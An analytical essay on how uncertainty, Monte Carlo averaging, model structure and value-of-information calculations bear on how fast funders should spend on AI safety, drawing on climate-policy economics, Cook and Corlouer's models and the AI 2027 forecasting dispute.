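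In *Optimal climate policy*, Crost and Traeger (2013) built a version of DICE whose decision-maker stays uncertain about climate damage and takes the possible futures into account in every period. They compared its policy with the average of the policies that are optimal for each possible future taken separately. The average was wrong in size and could even be wrong in direction, making uncertainty appear to call for a stricter policy when it called for a looser one, or the reverse.

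The same error can occur in the invented model, again with a correlation of −0.6. The central inputs are unchanged, so the best schedule for them is still 0.20. The average of the separate optima rises to 0.49, but the best single schedule falls to 0.18. An analyst who averaged the optima would tell the funder to respond to uncertainty with far more early work, when the best response is slightly less. Following that advice would lose about 4 percent of the value.

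Crost and Traeger also found that the averages of different climate policy measures could contradict each other. In their summary, the share of emissions cut goes up but spending on cuts goes down. Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, describe the same result with the share going down and spending going up. Their version is easier to explain. Costs rise faster than the share of emissions cut, so a mixture of strict and lax runs can cost more on average than a moderate run, even if it cuts less. In both versions, the contradiction comes from averaging quantities that don't move in proportion, as with s and √s above.

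Lemoine and Rudik found that averaging the optima is harmless in a two-period version of the climate problem only if two conditions hold. The later policy must be the same as if the policymaker knew the uncertain input, and extra uncertainty must give no reason for caution. They consider the first condition unlikely, and most utility functions that economists use violate the second. They still consider Monte Carlo runs useful for testing how sensitive a model is to its assumptions.

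Since the 1990s, several climate modellers have maximised average welfare over the draws. According to Lemoine and Rudik, this handles uncertainty correctly, but it fixes all later decisions at the start. The same limit applies to every best single schedule in this section. It may explain part of the gap that Crost and Traeger measured, since their decision-maker could adjust to events.

### What Jones's 8.1 percent means

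Jones found optimal spending of 15.8 percent of GDP at his central inputs and an average of 8.1 percent over random draws. The 8.1 percent is an average of the separate optima. In each draw, the person in the model knows how large the risk is and how well spending works, and in about a third of the draws the best choice is to spend nothing. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that uncertainty halves the right amount to spend. Jones calls the average "stunning", and in his conclusion he refers to optimal spending of more than 8 percent of GDP.

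Jones doesn't report the best single share, but his condition for optimal spending is simple enough to work it out by hand. Let x be the share of income that goes to reducing the risk. With his assumptions about utility, the condition for one known scenario is

1 / (1 − x)² = φ·δ₀·W·a·e^(−a·x), where a = −T·ln(1 − ξ)

The left side is the loss from giving up a little more consumption, which rises as consumption falls, and the right side is the benefit of the extra safety. W is the value of a person's remaining life once the danger has passed, measured in years of consumption. For a ten-year period it is 180 × 0.75 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 122, because ten of an average person's 40 remaining years will have gone by and Jones discounts the rest by 1 percent a year. The central inputs give x = 15.8 percent, which matches his result, and the condition also reproduces his figures for periods of 5 and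 20 years.

If the person has to choose one x for all draws, the right side becomes an average over the draws. The removable fraction φ, the risk δ₀ and the value W are independent and only multiply the rest, so their spread doesn't matter, for the same reason as with p. Their means give 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 = 0.61. Only the effectiveness ξ needs real averaging, because a depends on it and appears in the exponent. When ξ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.99 and T is 10, the average of a·e^(−a·x) is almost exactly 10.1 / (1 + 10x)². The condition becomes

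1 / (1 − x)² = 0.61 × 10.1 / (1 + 10x)²

Taking square roots gives (1 + 10x) / (1 − x) = 2.48, so x = 1.48 / 12.48 = 0.119. The best single share is about 12 percent of GDP a year, between Jones's two figures.

The comparison with 8.1 percent isn't exact, because Jones's draws also vary the period from 5 to 20 years. Averaging the right side over those periods too lowers the best single share to between 10 and 11 percent. Averaging the optima therefore understates the best single share here, though it overstated the best single schedule in the invented model. In both cases, the average of the optima gives too little weight to the draws with the most at stake. In Jones's model, those are the draws with a large, removable risk, which call for heavy spending.

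The gap is similar in Jones's other two cases. When he counts one future generation, the average of the separate optima is 18.4 percent, and the best single share for a ten-year period is about 23 percent. When the risk can be as high as 10 percent, the figures are 20.7 and 29 percent.

For the person in the model, the choice of method matters less than these differences suggest. With a ten-year period, spending 8.1 percent gives about 94 percent of the utility gain from the best single share, relative to spending nothing, and spending 15.8 percent gives about 95 percent. All of these figures are affected by the mismatch between years and decades in Jones's equations, so they are useful for comparing methods but not for setting a budget. Jones said in an interview for Stanford's business school that he could not give the exact right number (Gilson 2026).

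### Cook and Corlouer's joint runs

Cook's joint runs of November 2022 use the better procedure. He tried simple spending rules on the random draws and compared their results. He calls the best rules robust, apparently meaning that they do well over the whole set of draws.

The best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6 percent of capital per year. When the rate could change once, in 2030, the best schedule spent about 8 percent per year before then and about 6 percent afterwards. Cook concluded that funders were spending too little, at no more than 3 percent.

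Comparing these figures with the earlier result of about 12 percent a year, for a 2040 median and medium difficulty, does not show that uncertainty is a reason to spend more slowly, because the two sets of runs differ in too many ways.

| Feature | Runs at the central inputs | Joint runs |
|---|---|---|
| Spending rules | Any path over time | One fixed rate, or one rate before 2030 and another after |
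| Split between research and influence | The best split in each year | Always half and half |
| Money left when AGI is close | Unspent | The funder can spend part of it |
| Growth of capital | 20 percent a year, falling smoothly to 8.5 | Random, and sometimes negative |
| Number of runs | One for each case | Few samples, by Cook's own account |

The chance to spend late is probably important. Without it, any money left when AGI arrives is worth nothing in the model, which is a strong reason to spend early. The joint runs also assume that late spending is as productive as earlier spending, whereas the previous runs with a fire alarm assumed much lower returns to late spending, with a research exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.3. The higher returns in the joint runs favour saving.

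The spending rules also matter. A funder who spends 5 percent a year while capital grows at 8.5 percent, the long-run rate in Cook's central case, gets richer every year. The earlier runs could raise spending sharply around the likely arrival date, but a fixed percentage doesn't allow that. So the best fixed rate is a compromise between the rates that would suit different years, as well as between draws.

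Cook could have isolated the effect of uncertainty by running the same simple rules, with the same split and the same late spending, once at the central inputs and once on the draws, but he did not publish such a comparison. The joint runs do support his narrower claim that spending of at most 3 percent was too low, because the best fixed rate was above that even with late spending allowed.

He also tried four separate rates, for 2022–2027, 2027–2032, 2032–2037 and after 2037, and used a simple optimiser to search for the best combination. He warned readers not to take the result too seriously, since it needed more samples and a longer search.

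### Faults in the sampling

Monte Carlo results contain sampling error, because a different set of random draws would give slightly different averages. The standard error of an average is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the values and N is the number of draws. In the invented model, σ is 0.63 for an early share of 0.25, so the standard error is 0.020 with 1,000 draws and 0.010 with 4,000.

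That error is more than ten times the difference in average value between the 0.20 and 0.25 schedules, which is 0.0018. If the analyst scores the two schedules on separate sets of 1,000 draws, the one that happens to get more draws from scenario B will probably score higher, and the better schedule comes out ahead only about 52 percent of the time. If both are scored on the same 1,000 draws, the luck mostly cancels, and the better schedule comes out ahead about 94 percent of the time. Separate sets would need more than 600 times as many draws to get the same precision. Sharing the draws takes no extra computation, because the program generates and stores the scenarios once, then runs every schedule on all of them.

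Even with shared draws, an analyst can use too few. With 50 draws, an analyst comparing 0.25 with 0.46 would pick the worse schedule about one time in seven. Rare scenarios cause more trouble. If the distribution gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving within two years, there is an 8 percent chance that none of the 50 draws will include it, and the calculation of the best schedule will then leave out a danger that the funder meant to insure against. An analyst can check for this by repeating the calculation with new draws. If the recommended schedule changes enough to matter to the funder, the analyst needs more draws, or should sample the rare scenarios more often and reduce their weights to compensate.

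Choosing the schedule with the highest score introduces another error. Suppose ten schedules are equally good, and each has an estimated value with an independent standard error of 0.020. The highest of the ten estimates will on average be about 0.03 above the true value. If the analyst picks that schedule and reports its score, the funder should expect the schedule to fall short of that score. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. It gets worse as the number of candidates grows, which is a reason to distrust a search over many separate spending rates on a small sample.

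The analyst can easily remove the part of the curse that comes from sampling by scoring the chosen schedule again on fresh draws and reporting the new score. Fresh draws don't correct errors in the distributions. If Cook's guesses about the growth of money were too high, every new sample would contain the same mistake, and the search would favour schedules that score well because of it. Smith and Winkler's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior view of how good such an option is likely to be, so that the estimates with the weakest evidence move furthest towards that view. A funder could apply this by asking how much better than a constant rate any optimised schedule is likely to be, and trusting a larger claimed gain only as far as the evidence for the inputs allows.

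## Testing the equations as well as the numbers

The best single schedule in the invented model is an early share of 0.25. It would still be about 0.25 after a million draws, because every draw uses the same equation, in which the value of research is the square root of the work done. Varying p and m cannot show whether that equation is right. Cook's joint runs have the same limitation, because they keep the equations of Cook and Corlouer's main model.

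### Replacing the square root

The square root represents diminishing returns, but many other curves diminish too. One is the logarithm, which Cotton-Barratt used for problems of unknown difficulty. With it, the value of an early share s becomes

V = p·ln(s) + (1 − p)·ln(s + m(1 − s))

Moving a little money from later to now gains p/s for each unit moved, and loses (1 − p)(m − 1) / (m − (m − 1)s). The best share makes the two equal:

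p / s = (1 − p)(m − 1) / (m − (m − 1)s)

Multiplying out gives pm − p(m − 1)s = (1 − p)(m − 1)s. Adding p(m − 1)s to both sides leaves pm = (m − 1)s, so

s* = pm / (m − 1)

with a maximum of 1. At the central inputs this is 0.5 × 6 / 5 = 0.60, three times the 0.20 that the square root gives. Over the four scenarios, the best single schedule rises from 0.25 to 0.67.

With a logarithm, 1 percent more work is worth the same whether the total is small or large, so very productive later labour is no longer a strong reason to save. If p is 0.5 and m rises from 6 to 100, the best share to use now falls only from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall from 0.20 to 0.01 with the square root. An analyst who argues for saving because AI labour will be extremely productive is therefore also assuming a particular curve.

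The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so under a logarithmic model a funder who does no early work faces an infinitely bad result if AI arrives early. Counting research that already exists removes this problem, but it also lowers the best share of the budget to spend early. That share drops from 0.60 to 0.20 if the field already has as much research as the whole budget would buy today.

The two versions of V are in different units, so an analyst cannot compare their losses directly. One solution is to express the loss from choosing the wrong share as the fraction of the budget whose removal would do the same harm if the funder spent the rest in the best way. The table gives that fraction, averaged over the four scenarios.

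| Early share | Loss if the square root is right | Loss if the logarithm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 23% of the budget |
| 0.50 | 5% | 3% |
| 0.67 | 12% | 0 |

By the same measure, using 0.20 instead of 0.25 loses less than half a percent with the square-root curve. In this model, the choice of curve matters far more than the refinement from Monte Carlo propagation.

### Two published models of the same question

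The model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* treats all donors to AI safety as a single donor, who decides once a decade how much to spend on research. Nobody knows how much research is needed to make AGI safe. If the donor has funded enough by the time AGI arrives, the benefit is the logarithm of the donor's remaining money. If not, everyone dies and the benefit is zero.

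With a median arrival date of 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year. With AGI a century away, the donors spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year. Even with a median ten years away, they never spend more than 5 percent a year. For this decade, Cook and Corlouer get 25 to 35 percent a year with a 2030 median and 5 to 15 percent with a 2050 median.

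| Assumption | The toy model | Cook and Corlouer |
|---|---|---|
| Money left after AGI | Worth its logarithm | Worth nothing |
| Returns to spending | No penalty for spending a lot at once | Doubling a year's research spending gives 1.23 times as much new research |
| Growth of savings | Market returns | 20 percent a year, falling to 8.5 |
| What money buys | Research | Research and influence, both of which decay |
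| Timing of decisions | Once a decade | Continuous |

Part of the gap comes from how the models express spending. The toy model's annual rate is the share of capital spent per decade divided by ten, so 30 percent per decade becomes 3 percent a year. Spending everything in one decade would count as 10 percent a year, so the toy model's rate could never reach 35 percent. Spending half of the capital over ten years counts as 5 percent a year, but it is nearly 7 percent a year of the money that remains, ignoring interest.

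The treatment of leftover money explains much more, and an earlier draft of the toy model tests this directly. That draft gave leftover money no value and only minimised the chance of extinction. It spent a much larger share of the money each decade, and in some conditions all of it. The author changed the objective because donors who can buy only one thing will obviously spend a lot on it. Cook and Corlouer also mention that a funder might value leftover money, but none of their 40 inputs controls this.

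The logarithm is also a problem here because its value depends on the unit of money. Suppose the donors would have $1 billion left and can give up half of it to make AGI safer. If the model counts money in millions, doing so is worthwhile when it raises the chance of survival from 50 percent to more than 56 percent. If the model counts in hundreds of millions, the chance has to rise to more than 72 percent. The choice of unit therefore involves a value judgment about how bad extinction is compared with being poorer, which is easy to miss in the equation.

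The effect of the other assumptions is less clear. In Cook and Corlouer's model, spreading a sum evenly over ten years produces five times as much research as spending it in one, so leaving the spending to the last minute greatly reduces the research done. The toy model has no such reduction, which makes waiting more attractive. But in Cook and Corlouer's sweep, weaker diminishing returns led to faster spending, so giving their model the toy model's returns might widen the gap between the models. Slower growth of capital probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it, because even at 5 percent growth the best schedule was to spend money faster than it grew. To separate these effects, someone would have to change the assumptions one at a time in a single program until one model became the other.

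Cook and Corlouer also built a second model. In it, the funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and can use some of it up on work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. With a 2030 median, the funder should use up 5 to 10 percent of the stock a year, and with later medians at most about 3 percent. They say both models support faster spending. However, the second model counts money spent on training people as investment, so its low percentages don't show how fast a funder should spend money.

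Cook's best fixed rate over random draws, 4 to 6 percent, is close to the toy model's 5 percent, but this is weak evidence that either is right. The toy model's figure depends on leftover money having value, while Cook's runs give it no value and allow late spending.

### Letting events happen in a different order

A model's structure also determines which events can happen, and in what order. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from advanced AI by multiplying the probabilities of six steps that must all happen for a catastrophe. The calculation doesn't include time, so it doesn't account for whether researchers might make AI safe before the last step.

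A modeller with experience in health economics added this possibility in an essay for a competition run by the funder Open Philanthropy. In the new model, the outcome depends on whether a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI, a complete solution to the alignment problem, or an unrelated disaster such as a pandemic comes first. A program draws the dates for catastrophe and alignment from a 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk, and uses published estimates for the risk of unrelated disasters. The modeller fixed the probability of each step at its average so that only the new structure could change the result.

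The estimated risk of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI fell by about a third, from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. About 20 percent of respondents expected alignment before catastrophe, and the race between the two includes their answers. Comparing only the respondents' median dates, which were 2054 to 2057 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment, would suggest that alignment always comes slightly too late. The total risk fell by less than a third because some of the removed risk moved to other disasters that came before AI could cause one.

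The modeller doesn't claim that the race is generally better than Carlsmith's multiplication, since adding detail to a model creates new places for it to be wrong. The race treats alignment as one event that reduces the risk to zero, which is probably wrong, and the multiplication avoids that mistake by leaving the subject out.

Cook and Corlouer's model has a related gap. Another group might solve the problem first, but the model can represent this only through a higher discount rate, which treats the solution as a surprise. They call this unrealistic.

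A risk estimate also depends on whether the steps in the model lead to catastrophe or prevent it. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that catastrophe may be the default and that several things would have to go right to prevent it. Suppose someone gives each of six steps a 70 percent chance. The risk is 12 percent if all six have to happen for a catastrophe, but 88 percent if all six have to happen to avoid one.

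### The dispute over the AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It came with a model of when AI would be able to do any coding task that a leading company's best engineers can do, but faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extended a trend in METR's time horizon, which measures how long people take to do the tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, in this case 80 percent. The model drew inputs at random many times and gave the results as a probability curve.

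The model put about 45 percent of its weight on a curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

This never exceeds 10T. With the model's central value of T, 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal objected to this curve. A Reddit user had reduced the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median date of 2035. The 10 percent was one of the model's most influential numbers, but it stayed fixed in the random draws. titotal also fitted two curves, each with three adjustable constants, to METR's 11 data points. Both curves matched the data almost equally well, but one reached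 an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other reached a horizon of only a few months.

Titotal also tested the model by running it backwards. The equation for how much AI speeds up research implied that AI progress was 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools added only 3 to 30 percent. This kind of test, called backcasting, is one of the few ways to check a forecasting equation before the forecast dates arrive.

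In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters traced the backcasting failure largely to a bug. They paid titotal $500 and corrected the code, which made the median date about nine months later. Together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the forecasters' own, this fix moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of the milestone by the end of 2027 from about 55 to about 30 percent.

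They kept the curve. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite time horizon, and that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if it is faster than exponential. They also argued that each doubling should become easier because long tasks depend on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, and they said they should have given the curve more than 45 percent. They answered the point about nanoseconds by saying that anyone who shortens the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because a weaker AI is further back on the same curve.

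The argument from infinity shows that growth must speed up at some point if such an AI ever exists, but it doesn't show when. Lifland guessed that the effect becomes substantial once horizons reach weeks or months. Past data can't show when either, because METR had measured only much shorter horizons. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to how closely each side thought a model must match past data, and finds titotal too strict in places.

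In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. The group attributed more of the change to better modelling of how AI speeds up research than to new evidence about AI. Lifland then set his own median at mid-2032 instead of the model's late 2030, mainly to allow for mistakes he had not found and for shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the old model's forecast and thought the adjustment had turned out to be right.

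Fixing the faults titotal found in an equation made the forecast later, but it did not show that advanced AI was far away. A faulty equation can still give a date that turns out to be about right, and the group's dates have since moved much closer again, with forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

### Combining or separating rival models

An analyst with two plausible equations can sometimes write both as special cases of a more general one. In the invented model, the general form for the value of w units of work is

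(w^θ − 1) / θ

With θ = 0.5 this gives the same advice as the square root, and as θ approaches zero it becomes the logarithm. The best early share is then

s* = m / (m − 1 + k), where k = ((1 − p)(m − 1) / p)^(1/(1 − θ))

again with a maximum of 1. At the central p and m, θ = 0.5 gives 0.20, θ = 0.3 gives 0.40 and θ close to zero gives 0.60. The choice of curve has become an ordinary input, so the analyst can give it a distribution and include it in the Monte Carlo runs. If Cook's 90 percent range for the research exponent, 0.1 to 0.6, applied here, the best share would lie between 0.55 and 0.10.

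The AI Futures Project uses the same technique. A factor d gives the difficulty of each doubling of the time horizon relative to the one before, so growth is exponential if d is 1, faster if d is smaller and slower if d is larger. The original model used 0.9 for its fast curve, and the revised model has a median d of 0.92.

However, a general form includes only some of the possible curves. Lifland estimated how hard various increases in the time horizon would be without looking at what his answers implied for d. Comparing hours with weeks implied 0.93, and comparing weeks with years implied 0.7. No single d fits both, but he found no better curve that was as simple. Similarly, no value of θ represents a problem that research either solves completely or doesn't solve at all. If a solution takes 0.9 units of work, the funder should use at least 90 percent of the budget now, which solves the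 problem whenever AI arrives. If it takes 3 units, the funder can't succeed if AI arrives early and has to save at least 40 percent to succeed if it arrives late.

When rival models have too little in common for this, the analyst can run them side by side. The AI Futures Project did so in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), which adds evidence from AI's effect on research speed and from company revenue to the original method based on time horizons. The resulting forecasts were slightly earlier, and the group felt somewhat more confident. Agreement between models is good evidence only if they could have disagreed, and models from one team often share assumptions, such as what counts as the milestone.

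If the models disagree, the analyst can give each a weight and average the results. Bayes' rule explains how data should change the weights:

weight after the data ∝ weight before × probability of the data under that model

Two models that make the observed data equally likely keep their original relative weights, however much data there is. titotal's two curves make the data almost equally likely. The problem is worse for timing models, because no advanced AI has yet arrived to show how much the research done beforehand reduced the danger. The weights on these models are therefore opinions, and they depend on which models are on the list. Someone who adds three small variations of the logarithm and gives every model the same weight will move the average towards more early work. The right equation may also be missing from the list.

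Averaging has another problem when the models' values are in different units. Suppose the funder gives the square root and the logarithm equal weight and maximises the average of the two values over the four scenarios. The best early share is 0.56 with natural logarithms and 0.48 with logarithms to base 10, although the base makes no difference when the logarithmic model is used alone. To avoid this, both models would have to calculate the same quantity, such as the probability of a catastrophe. They would then need to include how much risk a unit of research removes, which nobody has measured.

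Weights make even less sense for the disagreement over leftover money. A funder either values that money or doesn't, so putting 60 percent on one objective would be a compromise between values rather than a probability that one of them is true.

The remaining option is to keep the models separate and report the best schedule under each, with the loss from following it if another model is right, as in the table for the square root and the logarithm. This avoids invented weights but leaves the funder to choose a schedule. The analyst must also decide which models to include. titotal advised people to look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI. Lifland agreed in general but found the advice hard to apply, because extreme uncertainty could mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next thousand years, or at least some weight on the short timelines of people at AI companies.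 Those two readings call for very different plans.

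## What it is worth to learn more before committing

A funder who doesn't know which value of p is right can sometimes pay to find out. A forecasting tournament or an experiment on how much AI helps safety researchers would reduce the uncertainty, but it would use money that could have gone to research. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing instead of choosing now. This gain is measured in the same units as the benefits of research, so the funder can compare a study with the research that the same money could fund.

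Ronald Howard, an engineer, gave the idea its modern form in 1966. He objected that the standard theory of information, from communications engineering, dealt only with probabilities and not with what was at stake. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. Howard worked out what the company should pay a clairvoyant to reveal each one. Knowing the rivals' lowest bid was worth 27 times as much as knowing the costs.

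Health economists adopted value of information analysis in the 1990s, after a dispute about statistical significance. Researchers often recommended a new treatment only if a trial showed a significant advantage over the old one. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should choose whichever treatment has the higher expected benefit, significant or not, and consider uncertainty when deciding separately whether to pay for more evidence. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, base their guidance for health services on the same separation of the two decisions, assuming a risk-neutral decision-maker.

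The argument applies to schedules. In the invented model, an early share of 0.25 has a higher average value than 0.10 but does better in only two of the four scenarios. A funder who waited for 95 percent confidence would therefore never choose it.

### Perfect information, one input, and an imperfect study

Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, give general formulas for health economists, and these carry over to a timing model with little change. Let θ stand for all the uncertain inputs. Without further information, the funder can do no better than the best single schedule, which is worth max_s E[V(s, θ)]. A funder who will learn θ before choosing can pick the best schedule for each case. The difference is the expected value of perfect information:

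EVPI = E[max_s V(s, θ)] − max_s E[V(s, θ)]

The two terms differ only in the order of the steps. The funder chooses separately in each scenario and then averages the results in the first term, but averages first and then makes one choice in the second.

If the funder can learn only p, the other inputs stay uncertain, and the funder averages over them after learning p:

EVPPI(p) = E_p[max_s E(V | p)] − max_s E[V]

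The extra P stands for "partial". A real study rarely reveals an input exactly. It produces some data X, such as a forecast, and the funder updates on it. The expected value of sample information is

EVSI = E_X[max_s E(V | X)] − max_s E[V]

A study's net benefit is the expected value of its information minus its cost. EVPPI(p) is an upper limit on the value of any study of p, because no study can be more informative than learning p exactly. If EVPPI(p) is below the cost of the cheapest study, the funder should commit now. Even if it is higher, a study may not be worth buying, because a real one captures only part of that value.

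### The value of learning p and m

In the invented model, choosing the best schedule for each of the four scenarios gives an average value of 1.440, and using the best single schedule for all four gives 1.277. Knowing both inputs before committing is therefore worth 0.163.

This figure is also the average regret of the best single schedule. That schedule, which spends 0.25 of the budget now, loses 0.008 in scenario A, 0.211 in B, 0.335 in C and 0.097 in D. About half of the average regret comes from scenario C, where the funder should have spent everything immediately.

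If the funder learns only p, the best early share is 0.02 when p is 0.2 and 0.94 when p is 0.8. Averaged over the two possible values of m, these shares give values of 1.845 and 1.003. The average of those is 1.424, so learning p is worth 0.147. If the funder learns only m, the best early share is 1 when m is 2, for a value of 1.000, and 0.11 when m is 10, for a value of 1.667. The average is 1.333, so learning m is worth 0.057.

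These gains are easier to judge as money. V is proportional to the square root of the budget, so taking away a fraction f of the budget multiplies V by √(1 − f). The funder could therefore pay up to 21 percent of the budget for perfect information and be no worse off, since 1 − (1.277/1.440)² ≈ 0.21.

| What the funder learns first | Expected value | Gain | Most it is worth paying, with a $100 million budget |
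|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.277 | 0 | 0 |
| m | 1.333 | 0.057 | $8 million |
| p | 1.424 | 0.147 | $20 million |
| Both p and m | 1.440 | 0.163 | $21 million |

The separate gains from learning p and m add up to 0.204, more than the 0.163 from learning both, because learning one makes learning the other less useful. A funder who has learned p already knows whether to save most of the budget or use most of it. Learning m as well only moves the share from 0.02 to 0.01 or 0.12, or from 0.94 to 0.71 or 1, which adds 0.016. Learning m first adds 0.057, and then learning p adds 0.106.

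Learning two quantities can also be worth more than the sum of their separate values. In Howard's bidding problem, it is worth slightly more because a company that knows its rivals' bid still needs to know its own costs to decide whether the contract is worth winning. An analyst should therefore calculate the value of a group of studies as a whole instead of adding up the value of each.

### An input can be worth learning without changing today's choice

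The spread of an independent p doesn't change the best single schedule, which stays at 0.25, but it does change the value of learning p. That value is zero for a funder who is sure that p is 0.5, 0.147 for one who thinks 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely, and 0.367 for one who thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely.

The reason is the shape of the best attainable value. Write W(p) for the value of the best schedule when the funder knows p but not m. For any fixed schedule, V is a straight line in p. W takes the highest of all these lines at each point, so it curves upwards. It is 1.845 at p = 0.2, 1.277 at 0.5 and 1.003 at 0.8. The average of the two ends is 1.424, which is above the value in the middle, and the gap is the value of learning p:

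EVPPI(p) = E[W(p)] − W(E[p])

A funder who must choose a schedule without learning anything more about p gets W(E[p]), however widely p is spread around its mean. A funder who learns p before choosing gains more when the spread is wider, because the best schedules for low and high values of p then differ more.

Checking only whether uncertainty about p changes the recommendation is enough for choosing a schedule today, but it would lead a modeller to conclude wrongly that p is not worth studying.

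Ranking inputs by how much of the variance they explain gives a third answer. Across the four scenarios, p accounts for 93 percent of the variance in the best early share and m for 6 percent, yet learning m is worth more than a third as much as learning p. Variance measures how much the best share changes, whereas the value of information measures how much is gained by changing the schedule.

Using the variance of V instead can mislead even more. Suppose the analyst multiplies every value in the model by a factor K, which represents how much safety research matters and is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9, independent of p and m. K would account for about 65 percent of the variance in the value of the 0.25 schedule, far more than any other input. But learning K would be worth nothing to this funder, because K changes the value of every schedule by the same proportion and so doesn't affect which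 one is best. Learning K would be worth something only if the funder could also spend the money on something else, such as malaria.

Replacing the square root with a logarithm changes the recommended schedule a lot, but learning p is still worth more than learning m. With the logarithm, learning p is worth about 16 percent of the budget and learning m about 4 percent. If the two curves are equally likely, finding out which is right is also worth roughly 4 percent, although it is hard to imagine a study that would settle it.

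### How good a forecast has to be

Suppose the funder cannot learn the true value of p, but a forecasting team reports either "0.2" or "0.8" and is right four times in five. Before the report, the two values are equally likely. After a report of 0.8, the funder should put 80 percent on 0.8 and 20 percent on 0.2, which gives an average p of 0.68. After a report of 0.2, the average is 0.32. Since only the average matters for choosing a schedule, the best early share is 0.65 after a report of 0.8 and 0.07 after a report of 0.2. The expected value before the report arrives is 1.329, which is 0.052 more than without the forecast.

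| How often the forecast is right | Average p after a report of 0.8 or 0.2 | Best early share | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 or 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.56 or 0.44 | 0.36 or 0.17 | 0.006 |
| 80% | 0.68 or 0.32 | 0.65 or 0.07 | 0.052 |
| 90% | 0.74 or 0.26 | 0.81 or 0.04 | 0.094 |
| 100% | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0.94 or 0.02 | 0.147 |

The value of a forecast rises roughly with the square of the distance between its accuracy and 50 percent, so a slightly informative forecast is worth almost nothing. A forecast that is right 80 percent of the time is about as valuable as a perfect study of m. A funder with a budget of $100 million could pay up to about $8 million for it. If it cost $2 million, $98 million would be left for research, and the expected value would be 1.329 × √0.98 = 1.316, still above the 1.277 expected without the forecast.

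The calculation assumes that the funder knows how reliable the forecast is. Suppose the funder treats it as right 80 percent of the time when it is right only 60 percent of the time. The funder then moves too far in both cases, to 0.65 or 0.07, and the expected value falls to 1.258, which is worse than ignoring the forecast. The forecast helps a funder who trusts it at 80 percent only if it is right at least 65 percent of the time.

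This is a serious problem for AI arrival dates. Nobody will ever observe p, because it is a probability, and AI will arrive early or late only once. We have to estimate the team's reliability from its record on other questions, which may be easier or harder.

### Calculating the values in a large model

Once an analyst has done a Monte Carlo run, calculating the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) takes almost no extra computation and no new runs, provided the program has scored every candidate schedule on the same stored draws. The analyst takes the highest score in each draw, averages those, and subtracts the highest average score of any single schedule.

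Learning one input out of 40 is harder, because the formula has an average inside a maximum inside another average. The direct method is a nested simulation:

1. Draw a value for the input of interest.
2. Holding it fixed, draw the other inputs many times, run the model, and average the value of each schedule.
3. Record the highest of those averages.
4. Repeat from the first step many times, average the recorded values, and subtract the value of the best single schedule.

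If the inputs are correlated, the second step has to draw the others from their distribution given the fixed value, which can be difficult. The number of runs also grows quickly. With 1,000 outer draws, 1,000 inner draws and 50 candidate schedules, a timing model needs 50 million runs for each input. *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Strong, Oakley and Brennan, 2013) describes a typical medical case with 1,000 draws in each loop and 10,000 simulated patients per draw. That makes 10 billion evaluations, although the paper gives the total as 100 billion.

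Using too few inner draws in a nested simulation biases the estimated value of learning more upwards, for the same reason as the optimiser's curse. Strong and colleagues tested this on a choice between two drugs with 19 uncertain inputs, where the value of learning the two response rates was about £248. A simulation with 1,000 outer and 10 inner draws gave £352, and they attributed about £131 of that to the bias.

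If the model is linear in the remaining inputs, the analyst can skip the inner loop and replace those inputs with their means. The invented model is linear in p, so the value of learning m, 0.057, was calculated using only p = 0.5. The model is not linear in m, so calculating the value of learning p requires averaging over both values of m. Rothery and colleagues also allow the shortcut when the remaining inputs multiply one another, if they are not correlated. They advise analysts to check such conditions before using it.

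The regression method of Strong and colleagues works for almost any model and reuses the Monte Carlo draws. In each draw, a schedule's value equals its average value given the input of interest, plus a deviation that is caused by the other inputs and averages to zero. Fitting a smooth curve to the schedule's value as a function of the input therefore estimates that average directly. The analyst fits one curve per schedule and takes the highest fitted value in each draw. The value of learning the input is the average of these highest values, minus the highest average fitted value of any single schedule.

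In the invented model, p takes only two values, so the curve has two points. The analyst sorts the draws by whether p is 0.2 or 0.8, averages each schedule's results within each group, and finds the best schedule in each. With enough draws, this reproduces the 0.147.

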